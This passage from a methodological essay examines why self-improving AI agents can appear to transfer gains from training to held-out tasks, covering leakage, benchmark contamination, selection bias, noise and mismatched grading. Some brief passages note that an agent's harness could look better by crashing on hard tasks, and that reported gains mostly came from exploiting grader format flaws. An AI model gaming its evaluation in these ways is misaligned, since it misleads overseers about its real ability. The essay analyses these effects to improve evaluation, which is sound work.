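Without leakage, D would equal C − G. Copying moves D towards zero but cannot reverse its sign. With a training gain G of 20 points and a clean held-out gain C of 5, copies in 30% of the held-out tasks raise the held-out gain to 9.5 points and move D from −15 to −10.5. If every held-out task were a copy, D would be zero. Copying is therefore easiest to miss when D is close to zero, because the result looks like full transfer and gives no reason to investigate.

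Failures of the two assumptions can shift D in opposite directions. A system usually does a little worse on a near-duplicate than on the original, which lowers D. But if the copies come from the training tasks on which the system improved most, its gain on them is larger than the training average, and D can become positive.

How much leakage raises held-out gains also depends on how the system learns. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores every training example and answers with the label of the closest one, so it scores perfectly on anything it has already stored. An agent that saves its solved tasks and looks up the most similar one works in much the same way. If the held-out set contains copies of training tasks, this agent's held-out score should rise more than that of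 an agent that edits a few lines of general instructions.

### Splits made at the wrong unit

Searching for duplicates will not prevent leakage if the evaluator splits the data at the wrong level. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes a project to recognise songs in live recordings of the band Goose. Each row was a pair of performances. No pair appeared in both the training and held-out sets, but performance A could appear in the training pair (A, B) and the held-out pair (A, C). Splitting by file would also have failed, because one show may exist in several formats whose files have different hashes. Splitting by track would have put songs from the same night in both sets. Those songs share a venue, a crowd and a sound mix, and a classifier that seems to recognise a song may partly rely on these shared features.

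Leakage can also occur when a dataset includes related people. Sasse and colleagues describe a brain-imaging dataset that includes twins and siblings, whose brain measurements resemble each other. Models predict better when the split separates family members than when it keeps each family on one side, because a sibling in the training set acts as a noisy copy of the person in the test set. Repeating the split many times does not solve this. As Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) explain in *Model validation in machine learning*, the repeated scores may agree closely even though none of them measures what the researcher wants to know. They count 600 segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units if the claim concerns new people.

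For a coding agent, the corresponding unit is often the repository. An agent that has practised on bugs from one repository may have learned how to build it, where its tests are and which module tends to break. This knowledge helps with other bugs in the same repository, so it raises the held-out gain part of the way towards the training gain. Copies have the same effect, but they affect only a few held-out tasks, while knowledge of the repository can affect nearly all of them.

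Whether it counts as leakage for training and held-out bugs to come from the same repositories depends on the claim. A company that wants an agent for its own code may care only about performance on new bugs in familiar repositories, and a split by bug measures that. The same split gives little evidence of performance on unfamiliar repositories.

### When the held-out set has more familiar tasks

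The held-out gain can pass the training gain if the held-out set contains more of the tasks that the system learns best. Suppose some tasks follow templates that the system can learn during training, and the rest are one-offs. The system gains g1 points on familiar-template tasks and g0 points on the rest, whichever set they are in. Familiar-template tasks make up a share a of the training set and a′ of the held-out set. Then

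training gain = a·g1 + (1 − a)·g0

held-out gain = a′·g1 + (1 − a′)·g0

and subtracting the first from the second gives

D = (a′ − a)(g1 − g0)

D is positive if the held-out set has the larger share of familiar tasks and the system gains more on them. For example, let g1 = 40, g0 = 5, a = 20% and a′ = 45%:

- training gain = 0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 5 = 12 points
- held-out gain = 0.45 × 40 + 0.55 × 5 = 20.75 points
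- D = 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 points

The system is no better at held-out tasks of either kind than at training tasks of the same kind. The held-out and training gains differ only because the two sets contain different proportions of each kind.

A careful evaluator can produce such a mix unintentionally. Suppose an evaluator randomly draws a training set and a held-out set of 100 tasks each, and in each set 45 tasks follow one of 14 templates. To avoid wasting computing time on repetitive practice, the evaluator keeps only one task per template in the training set. Template tasks then make up 14 of the 69 remaining training tasks, or about 20%, but still 45% of the held-out set. If the system can learn a template from one example, this produces the numbers above.

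Cleaning only the held-out set has the opposite effect. If the evaluator removes every held-out task that shares a template with a training task but leaves the training set unchanged, a stays at 45%, a′ falls to zero and D becomes −15.75, although the system has learned the same things.

Benchmark designers can also enrich a test set on purpose, as EvoAgentBench does by requiring every test task to share a procedure with a training task. This raises a′ above a unless the training tasks overlap with one another to the same extent. The effect is easy to overstate, though, since four of the five benchmarks that HarnessBank took from EvoAgentBench still had a negative D.

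One reason is that systems usually do overfit, so the gains on each kind of task are smaller in the held-out set. If the held-out gains are g1′ and g0′, the formula becomes

D = (a′ − a)(g1 − g0) + a′(g1′ − g1) + (1 − a′)(g0′ − g0)

The first term is the effect of the mix, and the other two are the gains the system loses on unseen tasks of each kind. If the gains in the example fall from 40 to 32 points on familiar tasks and from 5 to 2 on the rest, the held-out gain is 15.5 points and D is +3.5. D is positive even though the system has overfitted on both kinds of task.

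### Answers already in the pretraining data

A language model may have been trained on the held-out tasks and their answers before the self-improvement run began. No information passes between the training and held-out sets, so the held-out gain need not track the training gain. The effect on D depends on whether the system was already using what it had stored from those tasks before the run.

Contamination can raise the held-out score while lowering the held-out gain. Suppose the model's pretraining data included 30% of the held-out tasks and none of the training tasks, and the system gains 10 points on every task that was not in that data. If it already solves 95% of the leaked tasks at the start and does not improve on them, the held-out gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The training gain is 10 points, so D is −3.

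Now suppose the unimproved system solves only 40% of the leaked tasks, perhaps because it puts its answers in a form that the scorer rejects. If the run corrects this and the system then solves 95% of them, the gain on leaked tasks is 55 points. The held-out gain is then 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 10 = 23.5 points, and D is +13.5. The composition formula gives both results, with leaked tasks in place of familiar ones. Contamination makes D positive when, because of the run, the system starts using answers that the model had already stored.

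### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025, two research teams disagreed about whether something like this had happened to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They replaced the usual reward for correct answers with less and less informative ones. The training problems came from one collection, and the test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

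| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

With coin-toss rewards, the average training reward stays near 50% whatever the model learns. An evaluator who used the reward as the training score would find a training gain of zero and a D of about +21 points. But accuracy on the training problems, which this reward does not measure, may have risen too.

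Shao and colleagues pointed to code reasoning, rather than leaked answers, as the source of the gain. Code reasoning is their term for the model writing Python in its answer without being able to run it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. After training with coin-toss rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. Most Llama and OLMo2 models, which lack a useful version of this habit, gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse.

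Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, works. For each problem, GRPO samples several answers and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out. But GRPO also clips each update, which limits how far it can change the probability of a word, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

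Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) reproduced the gains and agreed that clipping matters, but argued that it amplifies memorised answers. If clipping stops an update from raising a word's probability by more than 20% of its current value, a word at 85% can never reach the limit, since 1.2 × 85% is 102%. A word at 50% can, so clipping limits only the less likely words. If the model has memorised a solution, it already gives that solution's words high probabilities.

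One test for memorisation gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

The team then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and used 700 for training and 300 for validation at each of two lengths. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding the inverse of correctness made performance collapse.

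The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. The experiment with fresh problems is less decisive because those problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They are bare calculations with long decimal answers, and the team gave partial credit for close answers. The team also reports that the model typically gave words in the ten-step solutions a probability of about 50%, so clipping would have had little to amplify even if contamination played no part. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which it could have done by using a memorised template but not by recalling memorised answers.

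Results on newer competition problems fit the contamination account better. On AIME 2025, which postdates all the models' training data, the uninformative and weak rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, rewards assigned by coin toss added 10.2 points. Each set has only 30 problems, so this comparison is rough.

Part of the disagreement concerns the baseline. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the official chat template, the fixed wrapper around each question, and that much of the apparent gain only brought the trained model up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several papers, including this one. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting the original model with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

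Later papers have not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation and searches Qwen's layers for where the model switches to stored answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both original accounts. They derive a bound on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small for the model to learn anything from it. They also report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math cannot explain, and cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

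*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaces the training tasks with strings of random tokens and trains an early version of OLMo-2 on them with random rewards. When the strings were accompanied by a line asking the model to solve a maths problem, held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the strings alone gave a very different result. The random strings could not have taught the model any mathematics, so the training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

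*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Shao and colleagues write in their revised abstract that gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in capability. For interpreting D, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. A training run with no information about correct answers can add 20 points on an old public benchmark, so a gain of that size there is weak evidence that the system learned anything from its training tasks.

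### Choosing versions by their held-out score

Held-out results can also leak through the choice of the final version, even if no version ever sees a held-out task. In the earlier proof that D should be zero or negative on average, the system picked the candidate with the highest training score. Suppose it picks v, the candidate with the highest held-out score, from the same fixed list. Swapping the two sets in the proof gives

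E[H(v)] ≥ max μ(i) ≥ E[μ(v)] = E[T(v)]

and therefore E[D] ≥ 0. Selection inflation, the winner's undeserved advantage, now falls on the held-out side. In the earlier example of 100 equally good candidates scored on 100 tasks, the winner would show a held-out gain of about 12.5 points, a training gain of zero and a D of +12.5.

The proof requires that training scores play no part in writing or choosing the candidates. Real systems usually write candidates using their training results, then compare them on the held-out tasks. Fitting the training tasks lowers D and selecting on the held-out tasks raises it, so the two biases can cancel and leave D reassuringly close to zero.

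A common safeguard raises held-out gains through leakage. The agent rewrites its own instructions after each round of training tasks, and the system keeps the new version only if it scores higher than the old one on a separate split. This blocks edits that help only on the training tasks, but using the split to select versions makes it a validation set, even if the system's designers still call it held-out.

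The bias from such a check can be large. Suppose a system goes through 20 rewrites in a row, and none of them changes its true success rate of 50%. The surviving version is the one with the highest score among 21, counting the original. If errors are independent, its score will be about 9 points too high on average with 100 tasks in the split, and about 19 points too high with 25. An evaluator who reported that score as the held-out result would see steady progress from a system that had not improved.

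People can also carry information from the held-out test into the system. In Meiklejohn's example, someone learns from a held-out test that the classifier confuses two songs, adds a rhythm feature to separate them, and runs the test again. The labels change the system even though they never enter the training process. The same happens when an agent reads the evaluation report before proposing its next edit. Stored files can carry the information too. Meiklejohn's project deleted 1,120 derived files after two separate failures, one of them a leaky split. One integrity check had passed only because both values it compared came from the same contaminated calculation.

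A held-out set therefore loses validity as people and programs use its results, but only for the systems those results influenced. Meiklejohn notes that a recording used to tune a song recogniser can still serve in an unrelated study of crowd noise. Dwork and colleagues showed mathematically in 2015 that validity declines with repeated access, as Roth (2026) recounts in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. Roth also cites classifiers' lower accuracy on the newly collected ImageNet images as evidence of this decline. That example is doubtful because Recht and colleagues themselves concluded that the new images were harder.

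### Effect sizes across 2,047 datasets

Roth's main contribution is to measure how much different leaks matter. Roth ran a clean and a leaky version of the same procedure on up to 2,047 data tables, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict, and measured performance by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

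| Leak | Mean increase in AUC |
|---|---|
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Ignoring time order (14 datasets with real dates) | 0.023 |
| Using test labels to encode categories | 0.021 |
| Training on copies of test rows, at a 10% rate | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Using test results to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
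| Scaling or otherwise preprocessing all the data together | under 0.005 |

Selection raised scores more than the preprocessing mistakes that textbooks emphasise, but the two largest figures need careful interpretation. Part of the 0.040 increase from choosing a configuration is the real benefit of choosing a better model, because the clean procedure picked a configuration at random. Roth estimates that noise accounts for about 90% of this effect at around 2,000 rows but only about 10% at 10,000. In a second experiment, choosing the best of ten seeds raised the score by only 0.016 with random forests and not at all with logistic regression, whose result does not depend on the seed.

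Duplicate rows inflated AUC most for flexible models. The inflation was larger for decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly, than for logistic regression, and the difference grew from 0.011 when 5% of rows were duplicates to 0.064 at 30%. This supports the concern about agents that store whole solutions.

Selection added much more when datasets were small. With 50 rows, choosing among configurations added 0.115 and choosing among seeds added 0.137, compared with 0.039 and 0.005 with 10,000 rows. Several of the agent studies above used 17 to 41 held-out tasks, fewer than the smallest samples in Roth's study. The comparison is loose, because Roth's training data shrank along with the test data, and classifiers on tables differ in many ways from agents that rewrite their harnesses.

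These figures also describe scores, and only some of the inflation would carry over to gains. A leak that raises the baseline and final scores equally doesn't change the gain, which is the difference between them. Selection does inflate the gain, because the evaluator picks the final version, but not the baseline, from many candidates.

### Training on the test task

A system can also do better on a test because it was trained for that kind of test, even if it never saw the test's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from leakage and do not regard it as malpractice. Examples include adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing the pretraining mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

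Researchers compared 56 language models. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data, and both gaps shrank to about half a point. The older models improved much more from this fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

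Newer models probably did better on MMLU because they were better at multiple choice, rather than because they had memorised the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no significant advantage when the team scored each answer by how probable the model found it as a continuation of the text. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models had an advantage about as large as on MMLU.

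A self-improving system can make the same kind of progress by learning how to submit an answer or what response length the scorer accepts. If the training and held-out sets use the same format, this raises both gains equally and D stays near zero. If the training set mixes several formats and the held-out set uses only the one the system has learned to handle, the held-out gain will be larger. The composition formula gives the size of this difference when formats replace templates.

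## Noise and unequal measurement of the two gains

An error in measuring either gain can make D positive even when the two sets respond equally to improvement and nothing has leaked. Some errors are due to chance, and others arise when an evaluator measures the two gains differently.

### Testing whether D differs from zero

The test needs each task's result before and after the improvement. A task's change is +1 if only the final version solves it, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 if both give the same result. The gain is the average change. If a share u of the n tasks improves and a share w worsens, the gain is u − w and its standard error is

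SE = √((u + w − (u − w)²)/n)

The two sets contain different tasks, so the errors of the two gains are roughly independent and their variances add:

SE(D) = √(SE(training gain)² + SE(held-out gain)²)

Here is an invented example:

| | Training set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 | 200 |
| Score | 40% → 50% | 55% → 70% |
| Tasks that improve | 18% | 22% |
| Tasks that worsen | 8% | 7% |
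| Gain | 10 points | 15 points |
| Standard error of the gain | 2.5 points | 3.7 points |

D is +5 points, with a standard error of about 4.4 and a 95% interval from about −4 to +14 points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time (z ≈ 1.1, p ≈ 0.26). Each gain is about four standard errors above zero, so the system almost certainly improved on both kinds of task, but the data do not show which kind it improved on more.

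Pairing the two results for each task makes the test more sensitive. If the evaluator had only the four scores and treated them as independent samples, the standard error of D would be 5.9 points, because that calculation ignores how many tasks gave the same result both times. Even with pairing, an 80% chance of detecting a true D of 5 points at the 5% significance level requires about 1,600 tasks in each set.

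With several attempts per task, each task's change is the difference between its two success rates, and the standard error of the gain is the standard deviation of those changes divided by √n. If tasks come in related groups, such as bugs from one repository, this formula underestimates the standard error, and the evaluator should treat each group as one unit.

Some published positive values of D would probably fail this test. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents RuHarness, which rewrites both an agent's harness and a list of criteria for diagnosing its failures. Averaged over the five domains of EvoAgentBench, the gains were 7.8 points on training tasks and 9.5 on held-out tasks with one model, and 9.7 and 13.5 with another, so D is +1.7 and +3.8. The published percentages are consistent with held-out sets of 36 to 100 tasks per domain. If about a quarter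 of the tasks changed result, as in the example above, each D would have a standard error of about 3.8 points.

### Why a ratio of gains is less stable

As with HarnessBank, a small training gain inflates the ratio of held-out to training gain. In the example above, the ratio is 1.5, and Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.2. If the training gain were 2 points and the held-out gain 7, D would still be +5, with nearly the same standard error, but the ratio would be 3.5 and would have no finite 95% interval. This is because a training gain of zero would be quite plausible, and the ratio grows without limit as the training gain approaches zero.

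A published case shows how much a small training gain matters. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits how many edits a system can make at once and rejects edits that look specific to one benchmark. They compared it with four other methods on Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark, with 120 training tasks and 40 held-out tasks.

| Method | Training gain | Held-out gain | D | Ratio |
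|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 3.6 | 2.3 | −1.3 | 64% |
| HarnessX | 2.4 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 92% |
| TTHE | 1.7 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 94% |
| AHE | 1.3 | 1.8 | +0.5 | 138% |
| RRSI | 1.1 | 2.3 | +1.2 | 209% |

RRSI has the highest D and the highest ratio, but Meta-Harness reached the same held-out score of 89.2%, so the two methods differ here only in how much they gained on the training tasks. RRSI's positive D therefore indicates less fitting to the training set rather than better performance on new legal tasks. The stronger evidence of transfer comes from other benchmarks, where RRSI beat Meta-Harness.

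Before each run, Xia and colleagues scored the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure how much two evaluations of it could differ. On the Harvey LAB training tasks, the difference was about 0.4 points. If RRSI's training gain had been 0.4 points lower, D would have risen from +1.2 to +1.6, while the ratio would have jumped from 209% to 329%.

### Variation between runs of the improvement loop

The standard errors above treat the final version as fixed. If the evaluator restarts the loop from the same baseline, the system will write different edits, keep different ones and finish with a different harness. Per-task errors from a single run contain no information about this variation between runs.

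Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separate two sources of variation in scores. Evaluation noise, with variance σ², is how much the score of one finished harness changes when the evaluator tests it again. Run-to-run variance, τ², is how much the true quality of the finished harness differs between runs. The variance of a score from one run and one evaluation is σ² + τ². An evaluator has to account for only σ² to show that a particular finished harness beats its baseline on these tasks, but has to account for both to support a claim about the method that produced the harness.

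The team measured evaluation noise and run-to-run variation with 1,030 independent runs of seven methods on four benchmarks. The standard deviation ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points for evaluation noise and from 0 to 12.3 points for run-to-run variation. In 171 published results the team surveyed, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 runs per method, but only 6 of the 171 results were averages over more than one run.

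Selection explains part of the variation. Zeng and colleagues took pairs of stored skills whose quality they had already measured and compared them using one new attempt per task. The better skill won 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. A loop that accepts edits this way will keep some harmful ones, and different ones in each run.

Run-to-run variation should affect D less than either gain alone, because a run that happens to find a good harness usually raises both gains. How much of the variation cancels is hard to guess from the spread of the scores. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, gives the standard deviation of the gain over three runs. For one agent's ability to update stored information, the final score had a standard deviation of 0.06 and the gain 0.01. For its ability to gather information, the figures were 0.01 and 0.05.

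Calculating D separately for each run is simpler. Suppose five runs give +5, −2, +9, +1 and +7 points. The mean is +4 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the standard error of the mean is 4.5/√5 = 2.0. That gives t = 2.0, below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level with five runs. All five runs also use the same tasks. If the held-out tasks happen by luck to suit this kind of improvement, all five values will be too high, and repeating the loop on the same tasks will not reveal the error. A bootstrap that resamples both the tasks and the runs accounts for both sources of error.

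Readers also need to know which sources of variation a published standard error includes. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, reports that the EvoScientist agent's score rose from 0.5053 ± 0.0058 to 0.5090 ± 0.0035 after self-improvement. The gain of 0.0037 is only about half its standard error. The published errors come from repeated tests of the same saved versions, so they leave out variation between improvement runs and variation due to the choice of tasks.

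### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested two methods that improve an agent by giving it a written memory. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) saves reusable workflows from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from successes and failures. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini and went through a stream of web tasks once, updating its memory after each task. It attempted every task before learning from it, so all the scores are for new tasks and the study cannot give a value for D. But the study shows how much a gain on new tasks can vary.

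Earlier work on these methods mostly reported a single run. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times on three benchmarks. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart for the agent without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. Across 12 task groups and two methods, adding memory increased the standard deviation in 17 of 24 cases, and in 11 of those by more than half.

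These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. Even if memory had no effect on variability, the measured standard deviation would rise by more than half in about 31% of cases, or seven or eight out of 24. With two other models, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 cases with one and 5 of 12 with the other, as expected from chance. Ye and colleagues accept that the evidence for amplification is weaker for these models. But the spread between runs was large with every model, reaching 13.2 points on one group of tasks.

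ReasoningBank raised the average WebArena score from 54.8% to 56.3%. A Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gave p = 0.23. With three more runs of each version, the averages became 54.2% and 55.6%, and p fell to 0.07. Even six runs on 812 tasks therefore did not clearly separate a gain of about 1.5 points from noise.

The stored memories suggest how the effects of early luck can grow during a run. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points along the surface of a globe. This occasionally produced an accepted answer, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. In runs where the formula entered memory earlier, the agent retrieved it more often in later tasks.

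Task order had a larger effect than repetition. WebArena's default order tends to put easier tasks first, perhaps because its creators wrote the simple ones before the hard ones. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7% in two different orders and AWM scored 49.1% and 49.8%, all below the 54.8% of the agent with no memory. ReasoningBank appeared to gain 1.5 points in the default order but lose about 4.5 in the shuffled orders.

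Task order mattered less in some other experiments. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders (56.0% and 56.4%) than in the default one (55.6%). *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) reports that an agent that fine-tunes its model on its own successes scored between 78.2% and 78.7% on ALFWorld in three different orders. An evaluator cannot know in advance whether order will matter, so the repeated runs should use different random orders of the training tasks.

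### Gains measured in different ways

More runs will not remove an error that affects every run in the same direction. Dropout is the usual example in neural networks. It switches off a random part of the network at each training step but leaves the whole network on during testing, so scores logged during training come from a network that is partly switched off. An untrained network is only guessing, so dropout has almost no effect on its score. Suppose an image classifier starts at 10% on both sets and would end at 90% on both with the whole network on. If dropout lowers the final logged training score to 84%, the training gain is 74 points, the held-out gain is 80 and D is +6, although the network does equally well on both sets.

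Logged training scores also lag when the software averages them over an epoch (one full pass through the training data), as in the Keras example. If accuracy on both sets rises steadily from 60% to 70% during an epoch, the logged accuracy will be about 65% for training but 70% for held-out data, because the software measures held-out accuracy at the end of the epoch. The difference shrinks as learning slows.

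Agents with fixed model weights have no dropout, but they can have the same lag. Suppose an agent's success rate rises steadily from 40% to 60% over a stream of training tasks, averaging 50%. If the frozen final version then scores 60% on held-out tasks, and the baseline is 40% on both sets, the training gain is 10 points, the held-out gain is 20 and D is +10. A stream that runs from easy to hard tasks also lowers the late training scores. In all these cases the remedy is to freeze the final version and run it on both sets under the same conditions.

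Best-so-far scores usually make D too low. A chart may show the highest training score reached up to each round next to the current version's held-out score. The training curve can then never fall, and it rises through luck even when nothing improves, which inflates the training gain. If the evaluator instead uses the best held-out score and the last training score, D is too high.

Zeng and colleagues show how large this luck can be. They generated 100 skills for Terminal-Bench, ran each one 16 times on ten test tasks, and estimated how well the best of K randomly drawn skills would do on each task. The estimate rose from 49.2% at K = 1 to 61.8% at K = 100. A control estimate, calculated as if all 100 skills were equally good, was only about 3.4 points lower at K = 100. So roughly nine of the 12.6 points would have appeared without any real difference between the skills.

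Giving the final version more attempts than the baseline can produce an apparent gain even if the agent hasn't improved. Ye and colleagues' agent without memory solved 54.8% of WebArena tasks on an average attempt, but solved 65.4% at least once in three attempts and only 43.3% all three times. If an evaluator gave the baseline one attempt and the final version three, and counted its best result on each task, the same agent would appear to gain 10.6 points. A retry that only the final version can use has a similar effect.

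If the number of attempts per task differs between the training and held-out sets, the two gains aren't directly comparable, even if each set's number stays the same before and after the improvement. Suppose the chance of solving each task in a single attempt rises from 10% to 20%. The gain is 10 points with one attempt, but 21.7 points with the best of three (27.1% to 48.8%). If the chance instead rises from 70% to 80%, the best-of-three gain is only 1.9 points, because the best-of-three score was already 97.3%.

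Crashed runs also need to be scored by the same rule on the training and held-out sets. For one of their benchmarks, Xia and colleagues counted a task as failed if its run was missing for technical reasons, so that a harness could not look better by crashing on hard tasks. *RecurSciBench* leaves out tasks that have no valid run. If a harness crashes on 10 of 100 tasks and solves 60 of the others, it scores 60% under the first rule and 66.7% under the second. Using the second rule only for the held-out set would add almost 7 points to D if the baseline never crashed.

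A weakness in one set's grader can have a much larger effect. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains reported for several self-improvement methods. In 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, they added one sentence to the original agent's instructions, typically telling it to use the only answer format the grader accepted. This recovered a median of 90% of the gain. When they repaired the graders and rescored the same evolved agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. If only the held-out set had a flawed grader, that alone could produce a large positive D.

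### Replayed and fresh tasks in SelfImprove-Bench

*SelfImprove-Bench* contains a less obvious mismatch. The benchmark tests agents on six games. After each new training instance, the agent receives feedback and may revise its harness, while the language model stays fixed. Now and then the benchmark gives the agent an earlier instance again, as a replay from which it cannot learn. It then measures improvement at five levels:

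- **G0:** replayed training instances
- **G1:** new instances of the same game at the same difficulty
- **G2:** harder instances of the same game
- **G3:** a different game that tests the same main ability (planning, reasoning or exploration)
- **G4:** a game that tests a different main ability

G0 and G1 look like the training and held-out sides of D. The benchmark expresses each gain as the percentage of headroom closed, with a reference score as the top of the scale. The next table gives G0 and then G1 for three methods. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons, AHE edits the prompt, tools and control code, and HyperAgents uses a second agent to rewrite the first agent's code.

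| Game | ACE | AHE | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm (planning crops) | −10.2 / 81.3 | 58.7 / −33.8 | 28.0 / 100.0 |
| Combat (card battles) | 9.7 / 6.6 | 93.8 / 99.2 | 62.5 / 100.0 |
| Sweepmine (finding mines) | −6.0 / 21.0 | −2.0 / 33.7 | 2.8 / 12.9 |
| Hero (inferring hidden rules) | −5.4 / 6.7 | 7.0 / 47.5 | −1.9 / −1.7 |
| MC (Minecraft) | −10.1 / 2.0 | −179.4 / 43.4 | 28.4 / 17.9 |
| Astray (mazes) | 11.4 / 3.3 | 39.6 / 6.7 | −1.2 / 20.0 |

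The agents closed more headroom on fresh instances in 13 of the 18 pairs. In raw scores the count is 14, because ACE's gain on Combat was very slightly larger on the fresh instances. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that agents usually improved more on new instances of a game than on instances they had already played.

The protocol suggests a simpler explanation, which is that G1 and G0 cover different stretches of the agent's improvement. G1 compares the first agent with the last one. G0 compares the agent just before it first encountered an instance with the agent at the time of the replay. The agent has usually been revised several times before that first encounter, and it may be revised again after the replay.

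Suppose a run has 20 new instances, and after every fifth one the benchmark replays the instance from five places earlier. The first replay, of instance 5, comes after instance 10. The agent has made four revisions when it first plays instance 5 and ten by the replay, so G0 covers six revisions, while G1 covers all 20. If every revision raised scores equally on old and new instances, the G0 gain would be 30% of the G1 gain.

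The starting scores fit this account. In 13 of the 18 pairs, the agent's average score on its first attempts at the replayed instances was higher than the initial agent's score on the fresh ones. On Sweepmine, for example, AHE rose from 0.150 to 0.436 on fresh instances, but it already averaged 0.432 on its first attempts at the instances that were later replayed. Nearly all of its improvement came before those first attempts, so G0 does not include it.

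This explanation is an inference from the protocol, and noise is a serious alternative. The table has one result per pair and no standard errors. If each pair were equally likely to favour either level, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 would occur about 10% of the time. The 18 pairs are also not independent, because the three methods share the same fresh instances. Some results also contradict the explanation. On Farm, AHE averaged 0.768 the first time it ran on the replayed instances, well below the 1.105 that its unrefined version scored on fresh ones.

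The scale exaggerates some of the differences. AHE's −179.4% on MC is a fall from 0.903 to 0.728, which looks large because little headroom was left. On Farm and Combat, the published figures imply that the reference was HyperAgents' own final score on the fresh instances. HyperAgents therefore gets 100% at G1 by construction, although its raw gains on both tasks were also larger at G1 than at G0.

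The type of instance matters too. Farm, Combat, Sweepmine and Hero generate new instances from a template at a chosen difficulty, so their training and fresh instances come from the same source. In these games the agents closed more headroom at G1 in 10 of 12 pairs. MC and Astray each use five fixed evaluation tasks, separate from the training tasks, and the agents closed more headroom at G1 in 3 of 6 pairs. With so few tasks and possible differences in difficulty, these two games provide little evidence either way.

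Because the benchmark saves each agent's state, an evaluator could check the explanation by running the first and last agents on all the training instances as well as the fresh ones. Both gains would then cover the whole run. If the gain were still larger on the fresh instances, the difference in timing could not be the reason.

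## Telling real transfer from leakage and an easier test set

Suppose D is positive and statistically significant, and the evaluator measured both gains in the same way. The system may have learned something general that helps more on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks. But the same two gains could also come from leakage, or from a held-out set where any improvement raises scores more than it does on the training set.

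### How a general repair helps more on held-out tasks

Suppose an agent can read only the first 2,000 characters of a file. It fails every task with a long file and solves half of the others. While working on its training failures, it rewrites its file reader to load files in pieces, and then solves half of the long-file tasks too.

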